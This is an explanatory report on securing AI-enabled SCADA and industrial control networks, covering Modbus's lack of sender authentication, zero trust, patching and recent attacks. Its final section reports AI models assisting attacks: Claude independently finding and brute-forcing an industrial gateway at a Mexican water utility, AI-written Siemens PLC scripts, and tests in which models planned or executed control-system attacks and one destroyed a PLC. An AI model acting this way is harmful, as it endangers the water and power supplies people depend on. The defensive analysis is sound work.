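# Zero Trust, Public Key Infrastructure and SCADA Security in AI-Enabled Critical Infrastructure

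## What is a SCADA system, and where is AI used in it?

A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system lets a few operators in a control room monitor and control equipment spread over many sites. Water companies use SCADA to run pumps, valves and storage tanks, and electricity companies use it for transmission lines and substations. Pipelines and railways have systems of the same general design.

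SCADA systems are a form of operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage other devices that do. The definition covers factory controllers as well as a building's heating and door locks. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, billing and customer records. When an IT system fails, a company loses or leaks information, but when OT fails, a tank can overflow or a city can lose power. NIST gives an example of how such a failure may spread. If a power company's SCADA system loses its microwave links, operators can no longer monitor or control part of the grid, a large generating unit may drop offline, and the imbalance can black out an area that includes water works and refineries.

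For decades companies kept their OT networks separate from their office networks. In *Cyber security of OT networks*, Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the end of that separation to staff who need plant data in the office or the cloud, cheap networked sensors, and analytics and machine learning that use large amounts of stored measurements. So AI is partly a cause of the connections that now run into control networks, and it also enters through them.

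### One measurement out, one command back

Suppose a town stores its drinking water in an eight-metre-deep tank on a hill and fills it from a pumping station in the valley. This example uses invented figures but a common mechanism. A sensor at the foot of the tank measures the water pressure and sends a current down a wire, 4 milliamperes for an empty tank and 20 for a full one. With 4.2 metres of water in the tank, the current is 4 + 16 × (4.2 ÷ 8) = 12.4 milliamperes.

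The wire ends at a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet beside the tank. A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, works through its control logic and sets its outputs, and each round takes milliseconds. The PLC beside this tank converts 12.4 milliamperes back into 4.2 metres and stores the result in a numbered memory slot. Some sites instead use a remote terminal unit (RTU), a similar device built mainly to report over long distances.

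The control room may be thirty kilometres away. A SCADA server there requests data from each site in turn, which is called polling. NIST gives intervals of 5 and 60 seconds as examples. The server sends each request by radio in an industrial protocol such as Modbus or DNP3. The PLC replies with the contents of the slot, and the server records the hill tank's level as 4.2 metres. Between polls, the server also monitors for urgent alarms from the sites.

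The server sends the number to the operator's screen, the human-machine interface (HMI), where it probably appears as a blue column inside a drawing of the tank. The server also sends the number, with a time stamp, to the historian, the database that stores a plant's measurements over time. Engineers use the historian's data for trend charts and regulatory reports, and the plant's AI models usually use it too.

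The operator sees the level sinking before the evening peak and clicks to start a second pump. The server sends a message to a different PLC, at the pumping station, that puts a 1 into the memory slot for "run pump 2". On its next round, the PLC finds the 1, checks any conditions its engineers programmed, such as whether there is water on the inlet side, and switches an output. This closes a relay, which starts the motor. The operator sees the flow rise a poll or two later.

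Much of the time, the operator only sends a set point, a target value such as "keep the tank at six metres", and the controllers run the pumps to meet it. Fast decisions happen at the site while the control room supervises, which is why the name SCADA begins with "supervisory". A command is just a small number in a memory slot. Vardhan and colleagues point out that Modbus in its ordinary form carries no proof of who sent that number.

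Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically add a safety instrumented system. This is a separate controller with its own sensors, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the systems described above, but some newer products let it exchange data with them.

### The Purdue model and the place of AI in it

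Engineers commonly draw an industrial network as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model, with the equipment at the bottom and the business at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* includes a table that shows where AI is used on these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published this guidance in December 2025. It focuses on models that learn from data, large language models, and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions. Ordinary control programs also make decisions automatically, but plants have run them for many years and they raise fewer new questions.

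| Purdue level | What sits there | In the water example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pump motor | A source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLCs at the tank and the pumping station | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
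| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, operator's screen | Models that look for early signs of equipment faults in SCADA data and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Billing, work orders, planning | Language models and agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of IT and OT data |

In predictive maintenance, a model learns from years of historian data how a machine's temperature, vibration and load behave when it is running normally, and how they shifted before past breakdowns. It then checks current readings for the same shifts. In a fictional example from CISA, a company wants 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator and hopes to cut downtime by 25%. The company gives the tool historical sensor readings and repair records, requires false alarms to be rare, and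 caps data collection at 80% of the network's bandwidth. CISA says a model error may lead the company to replace a part too early. It names no worse consequence, though a missed warning would presumably result in the breakdown the company was trying to avoid.

A model that runs inside a PLC has tighter constraints. It must share a modest processor with the control program and produce its output in time for the controller to use it, so engineers train it elsewhere and load a small, finished version onto the PLC.

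The levels describe functions and are only a rough guide to what is wired to what. CISA puts the historian on level 3, while NIST's typical SCADA layout has it on the same local network as the SCADA server and the operator's screen. CISA wrote that language models typically belong to levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data that the company has exported from its OT network. Two newer tools suggest that these models are moving closer to the operator's desk than the 2025 table implies. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a free test version of a tool that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and produces summaries for control-room use. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a comparable assistant for SCADA alarms whose AI model runs on the premises. A public test and a laboratory presentation do not establish that utilities depend on such tools.

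### AI that reads, advises or writes

The harm an AI component could do depends more on what happens to its output than on the level at which it runs. A component *reads* if it takes in measurements and produces a description, such as a demand forecast, an anomaly score or a summary of the night's alarms. It *advises* if it proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. It *writes* if its output changes a set point, a command or a control program without a person deciding first.

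CISA makes a coarser version of this distinction, between "passive" and "active" systems. Staff can put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's normal change procedure, whereas active systems influence control directly, and problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA therefore advises companies to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

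The water tank shows why the distinction matters when a model badly underestimates tomorrow's demand. If the model only reads, the operator sees a wrong forecast next to a correct water level, which is a nuisance. A steady run of such errors is more serious, since false alarms tire and distract the people who must catch the real ones. If the model advises, it may recommend leaving the second pump off, and an operator who knows that tomorrow is a public holiday can refuse. If it writes, the pump stays off, and only the limits in the PLC's program or an operator who happens to be looking can keep the tank from running dry.

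The two kinds of model also need different network access. A model that only reads data can work on a copy that the plant pushes out of the control network, so an intruder who takes over the model gains no route back in. A model that writes needs a path to the controllers, which an intruder who takes over the model may be able to use.

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode operators' manual skills and their awareness of the plant. With advisory tools, the middle category, operators may stop questioning the advice. They still press the button, but the model's recommendation has in effect become the decision. A company that classifies a tool as advisory should know how often its staff reject the advice.

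The type of technology also does not reliably determine the category. *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025), a paper for the International Water Association, comes close to suggesting that it does. In its examples, traditional machine learning predicts which pipe will fail and has low autonomy; generative AI drafts an incident report from SCADA alerts and has medium autonomy; and agentic AI adjusts pump schedules to demand and electricity prices and has high autonomy. These are good examples, but there are exceptions. A small conventional model that balances load inside a PLC can affect equipment without a language model, and the best-documented AI agents in grid operations only read data and advise.

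### How widely companies use each kind

No one seems to have published a count of industrial AI broken down this way, so the evidence comes from surveys that measured related things, and much of it comes from vendors.

The broadest independent figures come from US Census Bureau researchers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 18% of US firms used AI in April 2026, with manufacturing well behind information and finance. Among firms that had adopted AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing were the functions least likely to use it. Only about one in ten businesses answered the detailed questions, but that still amounted to about 117,000 replies. Based on interviews and a literature review, the OECD similarly described AI adoption in European Union manufacturing as "modest and highly fragmented".

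Water utilities appear to be further behind. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 study of 49 large US utilities, found that 12 had used AI in some form, and these uses were experimental, manual or partial. The sample was small and is now old, but it was random. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade survey of 100 water professionals, reports that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. Xylem, which sells water technology, cites 107 AI initiatives that utilities led in 2025, but that count spans much of the world and comes without a total number of utilities, so it cannot show how common AI is.

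The most detailed account of working AI agents in the electricity sector comes from their vendor. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, an employee of the software company OATI, describes a production system that OATI built with the California grid operator. Owners of power plants and lines must request the operator's permission before taking equipment out of service, and the operator receives more than 700 new requests a day. Each night, language-model agents review over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. They flag anomalies and answer questions about procedures with citations. Human reviewers see the agents' advice and the evidence for it, and make the final decision. Khuhro reports the system's speed but not its error rate.

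A product can have AI features that are not in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, a review by the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), grades SCADA and other grid software on a four-step scale, from no evidence of AI to AI built into the core of the product. INL cautions that it based the grades on vendors' public claims, which it has not tested and which may overstate what the products do.

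There is little evidence that AI that writes commands is widely used. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, describes AI adoption in grid operations as accelerating for forecasting, asset intelligence and system planning, but still limited in real-time autonomous control. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), from the security vendor Nozomi Networks, also reports little use of agents, although it covers only AI for cybersecurity in industrial networks. It summarises a survey that Nozomi sponsored with another vendor, BlastWave. Some 88% of respondents were using, testing or planning such AI, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several functions and 5.0% had agents in production. The sponsors sell such tools and have little reason to understate demand, so the low deployment figures are somewhat more believable than the high figure for interest.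 Only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation, so most of the others may not know which of their AI tools can affect physical equipment.

Zero trust is meant to make every attempt to access a controller, database or program pass its own check, whether it comes from an operator, a supplier or an AI component, and wherever in the network it starts. Public key infrastructure (PKI) is meant to give devices, people and programs identities that others can verify. For example, a pump controller that can check these identities can distinguish its own SCADA server's commands from forged ones.

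## Why can IT security practices not simply be copied into control networks?

Zero trust and PKI come from office IT, where computers are fairly new and staff can restart them when they malfunction. A security measure that is harmless in an office can stop a plant when used in its control network. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Vulnerability Analysis of Energy Delivery Control Systems* (2011) warns that security tools for business computers can break an energy control system and cause a power cut as bad as one from a deliberate attack. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three government departments, calls the blanket use of IT-focused zero trust in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible".

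NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares the two kinds of system, roughly as follows:

| | Office IT | Control network |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often acceptable | High or irregular delay unacceptable |
| Restarting a machine | An ordinary repair | May interrupt the process |
| Outages | Often tolerable | Planned days or weeks ahead |
| Equipment life | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer |
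| Technical support | Many suppliers | Usually a single vendor |
| Main concern | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then protection of the process |

Vardhan and colleagues estimate that controllers stay in use even longer, 15 to 25 years, well after vendors stop supporting them.

### Five routine measures on a running plant

An IT department finds out what is on its network by scanning it. A program sends a short message to every possible address to see which ones respond, then tries the ports on each machine to learn what software is running. Office computers handle this easily, but it can make a controller malfunction. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) describes three cases. On one network, a ping sweep, the mildest kind of scan, activated a controller on standby, and a nine-foot robotic arm swung through half a circle. The only person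 in the room was out of reach. Another sweep, run to take an inventory, hung a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. At a gas utility, consultants testing the office network strayed into the SCADA system and locked it up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Duggan blames failures during scans on slow processors and networks, which the extra traffic can overwhelm, and on sloppy programming that goes unnoticed in regular use. A PLC that has received the same few correct requests for ten years may contain faults that nobody has triggered, and a scanner sends the odd messages that trigger them.

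These cases are over twenty years old, but the problem persists. *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) reports tests of 28 tools on real industrial devices. Ordinary scans put devices into a failure state that cleared only when someone switched the power off and on. The vendor replied that the PLC had reached the end of its life, although many plants still use it.

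Plants therefore build their inventories mainly by listening to network traffic. A switch copies the traffic to a computer that analyses it and sends nothing. Staff add what they find in configuration files or by following cables on foot. Listening can miss a lot. In the 2022 tests, six passive tools could identify only the one device that used Modbus. CISA accepts active scanning of newer equipment, or scanning through the devices' own industrial protocols. Slower scans are another compromise. *Network Scanning and Mapping for IIoT Edge Node Device Security* (2019) describes a scanner that waits 100 milliseconds between ports, because high scan rates can disturb a PLC's control of its process.

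Monthly patching is difficult because a patch usually requires a restart, and the control program does not run while the PLC restarts. At the water company's pumping station, ten minutes without a PLC may be acceptable on a night when the tank is full. A process that runs around the clock has no comparable idle period, and monthly patches over a 15-year life would interrupt it 180 times. NIST also expects both the vendor and the owner to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and some equipment needs revalidation afterwards. Revalidation is a particular burden for safety instrumented systems because an approval typically covers one combination of hardware, firmware and program. After a patch, the owner may have to prove again that the system stops the process at the right limits.

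A patch must also pass through management of change, the formal procedure for any change that could affect the industrial process. CISA describes a review board on which engineers check that the change works, safety specialists look for effects on safety systems, and operators decide when they can spare the equipment. Other members consider maintenance costs and whether an old cabinet has the space and power for new hardware. After a manager approves the change, staff take a full backup immediately before and after the work. CISA wants changes to zero-trust policies to follow the same procedure, so an access rule that an IT department could change in an afternoon may take far longer in a control network.

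Until a device is patched, the plant can protect it by cutting its unnecessary connections, monitoring it more closely, or setting a firewall to drop messages that exploit the flaw. But CISA wants owners to patch gateways and remote-access servers more often than other devices, because they protect the way into the control network.

Many office systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords. In a control room, this can shut out an operator who mistypes while alarms are sounding. An intruder who cannot guess the password can also enter wrong ones deliberately until no operator can log in. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable". Some plants let operators share an account and rely partly on the locked control-room door, but the records then do not show which operator acted. For emergencies, CISA suggests break-glass accounts, which bypass normal checks but expire quickly and leave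 a detailed record. Remote users should face stricter checks, including a second proof of identity, at a jump host, the single hardened computer through which they must enter.

Office computers also tend to carry an endpoint agent, a program that monitors the machine and blocks what appears malicious. Many controllers cannot run one. Their makers often combine the operating system and the application in a package to which the owner cannot add software, and the processor may have little capacity to spare. The agent may also not support the old operating system on an engineer's workstation. NIST notes that owners can lose vendor support if they install other companies' software without approval, and warranties may carry similar conditions. Blocking is also risky, because the agent might stop a rarely used programming tool during an urgent repair.

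CISA advises owners to test agents for compatibility and carefully limit what the agents may block. On simple devices, staff can instead monitor processor load, new processes and changed settings. These devices seldom change, so a new process is a better warning sign than on an office laptop. Network sensors need no software on the device, but they usually miss an intruder's abuse of remote access until harmful commands begin.

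Most agents now also depend on a two-way connection to the vendor's cloud. In a control network, that connection is a permanent opening to the internet, and an isolated network cannot provide it. CISA prefers a staging server in the buffer zone between the office and control networks, which downloads updates and pushes them inwards. Monitoring data can similarly travel one way, outwards. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (Byrne, Abukhousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test of this on two power meters. A switch copied the traffic between the meters and a SCADA computer to a monitoring server with no network address, and a second machine sent the resulting alerts to the cloud over an outbound-only connection. During simulated attacks, the average reply time rose from 5.51 to 5.52 milliseconds for one meter and from 6.22 to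 6.33 for the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. All 5,575 alerts reached the cloud, taking 3.4 seconds on average.

The timing result is plausible because copying a message should barely delay the original. However, it comes from one switch and ordinary meter readings, so it is weak evidence about the much faster messages that protect a substation. The detection figures are harder to assess because the system counted 1,825 unauthorised write attempts, the same as the number of routine timing samples from the Modbus meter in that phase, and Byrne and colleagues do not explain the match. They acknowledge that their one-way rule depends on software settings. A data diode gives more assurance because it enforces the direction in hardware.

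### A Modbus write request, field by field

With some IT practices the obstacle is simpler, because the equipment has no means of carrying them out. Checking who sent a command is one of them. Suppose the operator at the water company sets the hill tank's target level to six metres. The PLC at the pumping station keeps this target, in centimetres, in memory slot 40, which Modbus calls a register. The SCADA server sends it twelve bytes over Modbus/TCP, the version of the protocol for ordinary computer networks. In hexadecimal notation, where two characters stand for one byte, they could be:

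| Field | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | 00 2A | A number chosen by the sender to match the reply to the request |
| Protocol identifier | 00 00 | This is a Modbus message |
| Length | 00 06 | Six more bytes follow |
| Unit identifier | 01 | Which device should act, if several share a network address |
| Function code | 06 | Write a single register |
| Register address | 00 28 | Register 40 |
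| Register value | 02 58 | 600 centimetres |

*MODBUS Application Protocol* (Dube and Camerini, 2002), a draft specification by two employees of the PLC maker Schneider, describes how a device handles a request to write a value. The device checks that it supports the function, that the address exists and that the value is valid, then writes the value and returns a copy of the request as confirmation. It never checks who sent the request, and no field would let it do so, because the unit identifier names the recipient and anyone can make up a transaction number. Dube and Camerini remark that the protocol is "not inherently secure".

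A laptop plugged into a spare socket at the pumping station could therefore send the same message with 03 84 as its last two bytes. This would set the PLC's target level to nine metres in a tank eight metres deep, and the tank would overflow unless engineers had programmed an upper limit.

The network adds an error check to each message, but this catches only accidental damage, because a forger can also calculate a correct check value. It also adds the sender's network address. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) describes an optional list of permitted addresses that lets a device refuse connections from all others. The list would probably stop the stray laptop, but not an intruder who had taken over the SCADA server, whose address is permitted. Nor would it block any other program on that server, including an AI tool meant only to read data. Zero trust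 is supposed to replace this kind of trust, which is based on network location.

Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) defines a secure version of the protocol that sends the same twelve bytes through a protected channel, in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. The receiving device can then check whether the sender's role permits each command. Both ends need to support this, and many older PLCs do not. Even where such options exist, plants often leave them off to simplify integration or keep older devices working, according to CISA.

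Investigations are also harder because commands do not identify their sender. After a break-in on an office network, staff can usually work out who did what from login records. PLCs keep few logs, and Vardhan and colleagues point out that attackers can issue critical commands without leaving an audit trail, so investigators can rely only on captured network traffic and the SCADA server's own records. A PLC that logged the write request could record the network address it came from, but not the person or program that sent it. CISA therefore advises plants to collect other evidence, such as engineering files and process data.

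### Safety, availability and false data

OT puts confidentiality last. In the water tank example, an outsider who learns the water level can do little harm with it, but the town may run dry if operators cannot see the level or start a pump. NIST considers a security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, even if it protects data well. The same priorities affect how engineers use cryptography. CISA ranks signing, which shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, above encryption, which hides the content. One reason is that operations can continue after a certificate expires if the messages are still readable.

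People often shorten this ordering to "availability first", which can mislead. Suppose an intruder alters the readings from the hill tank, so that the SCADA server keeps receiving 4.2 metres while the real level climbs past seven. Every device works and every message arrives on time, so availability is unaffected. The operator sees nothing wrong and leaves the pumps on until the tank overflows. The harm comes from a loss of integrity, which in a control network is a safety matter. The historian also stores the false readings, and the plant's AI models may later be trained on them.

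A plant should sometimes shut down. CISA says that if an owner detects an intruder in the safety network, shutting down can limit the damage to lost money. Confidentiality also matters when the secret gives access to something. The monitoring system in the power-meter experiment detected 266 cases of login details crossing the network in plain text, and anyone who reads such a password may be able to use it. Where encryption is worthwhile, CISA would start with register addresses and function codes, which reveal what a command is meant to do. Constantly changing measurements are often less sensitive.

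### Is OT really a special case?

Many security failures in control networks have little to do with the differences between IT and OT. Vardhan and colleagues describe default passwords, shared engineering logins and missing multi-factor authentication as pervasive in installed PLCs and operator screens. They also find that most documented intrusions into OT began in the office network, for example through phishing or unpatched remote-access software. Taking a pump controller off the public internet or changing its default password requires no understanding of control loops, and timing and safety concerns don't justify leaving a default password on a login page exposed to the internet. Seen this way, the claim that OT is special is partly an excuse, and some owners may well use it as one.

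The usual explanation for exposed control systems is that many owners do not know about the exposure or have nobody to fix it. A contractor may have installed a modem years ago to avoid a long drive, and a plant that cannot scan its network freely will be slow to find it. CISA says that automated inventory tools may give only partial results, and that covering every part of a network can cost too much. The person who could fix the problem is often a control engineer who also has to run the plant, and the site may be hours away.

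Operational technology (OT) differs from office IT more in how hard it is to fix security problems than in forgotten equipment or too few staff, which small offices also have. Changing a password takes a minute in an office, but in a plant the SCADA server and a contractor's laptop may both depend on the old one, and some service accounts have passwords built in. Someone has to trace these dependencies before the change, or the control room may lose contact with the site.

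The faults are therefore mostly ordinary, but they need unusual repairs inside the control network. IT practices need few changes at the network's edge, where owners can remove devices from the internet, patch remote-access servers and stop using the same passwords on the IT and control networks. An owner who can spare only one engineer should probably start at the edge.

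## How have control networks been attacked, and what has AI changed?

Most of the recent attacks described here began at a firewall, modem or controller that anyone on the internet could reach. The intruders seldom needed a new software flaw because they could log in, often with a password that the manufacturer or installer had set, and the equipment behind the login accepted their commands.

### Access held in reserve

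Some intruders keep their access for years without doing damage. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they say works for the Chinese state. It had broken into the IT networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The group often got in through a flaw in a firewall or in a virtual private network (VPN) gateway, the device through which staff connect from outside. It then stole administrators' passwords and used tools built into Windows, so its activity looked much like an administrator's.

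The agencies judged that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and that the group was preparing to move into control systems and disrupt them in a crisis. Multi-factor authentication would have made the stolen passwords less useful. Monitoring for unusual behavior by legitimate accounts would also have helped, because there was little malware for antivirus software to find.

### Poland, December 2025

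On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, an attacker hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

Each farm had a single device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. Its login page was accessible from the internet and required only a password. CERT Polska could not establish how the attacker got in, because the attacker reset these devices to factory settings and erased most of their logs. Some of the devices had had serious security flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms. Many of the farms had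 divided their networks into segments, but the attacker now controlled the firewalls that separated them.

At most farms, the attacker used a default password to load corrupted firmware onto the remote terminal units (RTUs), which then restarted endlessly. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating power. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

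Reports that these sites ran unverified firmware are accurate, but the RTU's manufacturer did offer a check of the firmware's digital signature. Owners had to switch it on, and none had. Only one of the four firmware versions in use at the farms was new enough to include the check, and a flaw in that version would have let an attacker bypass it. Replacing default passwords would have protected more sites. At some farms, operator-screen computers still used the installer's default password, and the attacker wiped them. Where the password was different, the attacker tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

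The larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, had a jump host for remote users. It provided little protection because the VPN portal stored some users' jump host passwords. After logging in to the portal, the attacker used a saved bookmark to open the jump host without a further check. The attacker later launched a data-wiping program on more than 100 computers, but an endpoint agent detected changes to decoy files and stopped the program. The computers ran Windows, and the objections to using such agents in control networks are weakest for Windows machines.

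The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, suffered the clearest physical effect. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reconstructs a route that began at a wind farm:

1. The attacker entered the wind farm through its firewall and logged in to a mobile router there.
2. The router belonged to a private mobile network, a closed part of the phone network that the local electricity distributor used to reach equipment at many companies' sites.
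3. This network allowed any device to contact any other. The attacker scanned it and found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password.
4. That controller was also connected to the plant's control network. The attacker explored the network for a week, then stopped several PLCs and locked them with a new password.

The steam turbine and process water treatment shut down, but customers did not lose heat or electricity. Operators reset the PLCs, which erased their logs, and reloaded their programs from backups. The plant's managers first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, because contractors were working there that day.

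The distributor required sites to communicate with its control room over a serial link, which made it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to attack the distributor. But it had set no rules for the router's administration page, and the mobile network did not isolate the sites from each other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack through a private mobile network. It found the same permissive setting at other Polish companies, and recommends that plants treat a private mobile network they do not control as no more trustworthy than the internet.

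Investigators disagree about the culprit. CERT Polska found that the attacker's servers and routers largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The industrial security company Dragos blames Electrum, a group that shares technical traits with Sandworm, according to CIO Influence. Western governments link Static Tundra and Sandworm to different Russian intelligence services.

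### American water utilities, 2026

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and five other US bodies, 2026) describes a campaign that has disrupted water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026. The attackers rented servers, installed the PLC manufacturers' own programming software and connected to PLCs on the public internet. They copied the control programs, changed them and in some cases disabled alarms and shutdown logic. They also altered the data on operators' screens.

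At one site the new program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Such a change could remove the upper limit that keeps the pumps from overfilling the hill tank. The FBI and its partners report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

A cruder wave of attacks followed in late July. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that utilities in at least seven states had lost control of two Rockwell Automation PLC models (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers had locked out staff by changing the PLCs' passwords and network addresses. Some sites lost water pressure and others flooded. Cybersecurity Dive later put the number of states at 12 and reported sewage floods.

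More than 30 of the affected water systems were in Minnesota. In the town of Braham, an operator arrived on a Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump not working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits a water tower with saving a town's supply. Most utilities kept running by operating equipment manually and reported no harm to water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. So stored water and staff who could still work the valves limited the harm after the electronic defences had failed.

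The missing control was a gateway between the PLC and the internet. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, the FBI and EPA mainly advise taking PLCs off the internet, giving them strong and unique passwords, and letting them communicate only with expected devices. Exposed equipment is easy to find. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) cites Cato Networks, which recorded over 235,000 automated attempts to read Modbus registers in three months of 2025. All the attempts to write to registers came from one machine.

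The evidence that Iran was responsible is stronger for the spring campaign than for the July wave. The FBI and its partners attribute the spring campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July that US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit in the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definitive conclusion. British newspapers also blamed Iran-backed hackers for a four-day shutdown of a UK power plant at around the same time. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, notes that the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown.

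### What attackers have done with AI

None of the break-ins described so far needed AI, but CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the program that wiped files at the manufacturing company in Poland. The code contained nonsensical comments. It overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting everything.

AI did far more of the attacker's work in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to help break into several government bodies there. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines one victim, the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, using more than 350 artifacts that another security firm recovered. Most were scripts written by the models.

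The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and had Anthropic's model, Claude, survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway. This software passes data between control systems and the office, and lets users monitor and control equipment through a web page. The attacker had shown no interest in control systems and had not told Claude to look for them. Claude identified the gateway's purpose, rated it as a valuable target and found that a single password protected it. It then studied the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control network.

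The utility was fortunate that the password was good, because the gateway was reachable from the office network and logging in required only a password. Dragos was more concerned about the speed of the attack. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker entering the office network, while manual surveys usually take considerably longer. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program to explore the network and steal data, and fixed it as failures appeared.

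In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA published advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It warns that attackers are using AI to write scripts that attack a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers find exposed controllers through internet scanning services, and their scripts pass for ordinary monitoring tools while reading and writing the controllers' memory. Targets include manufacturers, energy companies and water utilities.

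The agencies call this an active threat, but they describe reconnaissance and preparation. They do not report a damaged plant, name an attacker or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. The Iranian-affiliated group had also targeted Siemens controllers, so it may be connected to this activity, but the agencies do not say so.

### What tests have found

Tests show how models might help a more determined attacker. The most widely quoted figures come from Frenos, which sells security testing for industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave 10 AI models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. In 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time.

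Frenos did not carry out these plans against a plant, and a plan that looks complete can still fail at the first password, as happened in Monterrey. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, less often than the best foreign model with downloadable weights, at 36.2%, perhaps because they refused some requests. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check this or repeat the test. Frenos also has an interest in alarming results, although its researchers say that they used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores.

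The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out attacks on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company's office network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during an attack added roughly the same number of completed steps, and the institute saw no levelling off.

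According to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the institute reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in about three of ten attempts. Completing the attack is better evidence of ability than writing a plan for one. A real plant may still be harder to attack, since its staff can disconnect equipment or run it by hand.

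Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to reproduce attacks against a model water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had first built tools that made it easier for Claude to act on the network. An unskilled attacker would have to get such tools elsewhere or work without them.

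Researchers at the security company Forescout had a working attack on one PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Their findings were more cautious than the resulting headlines in September 2026, which reported that AI could exploit flaws in PLCs. Claude followed many false leads, and a researcher had to steer it and help it understand the device's code. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model usage. After that, Claude wrote two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, Claude destroyed the PLC.

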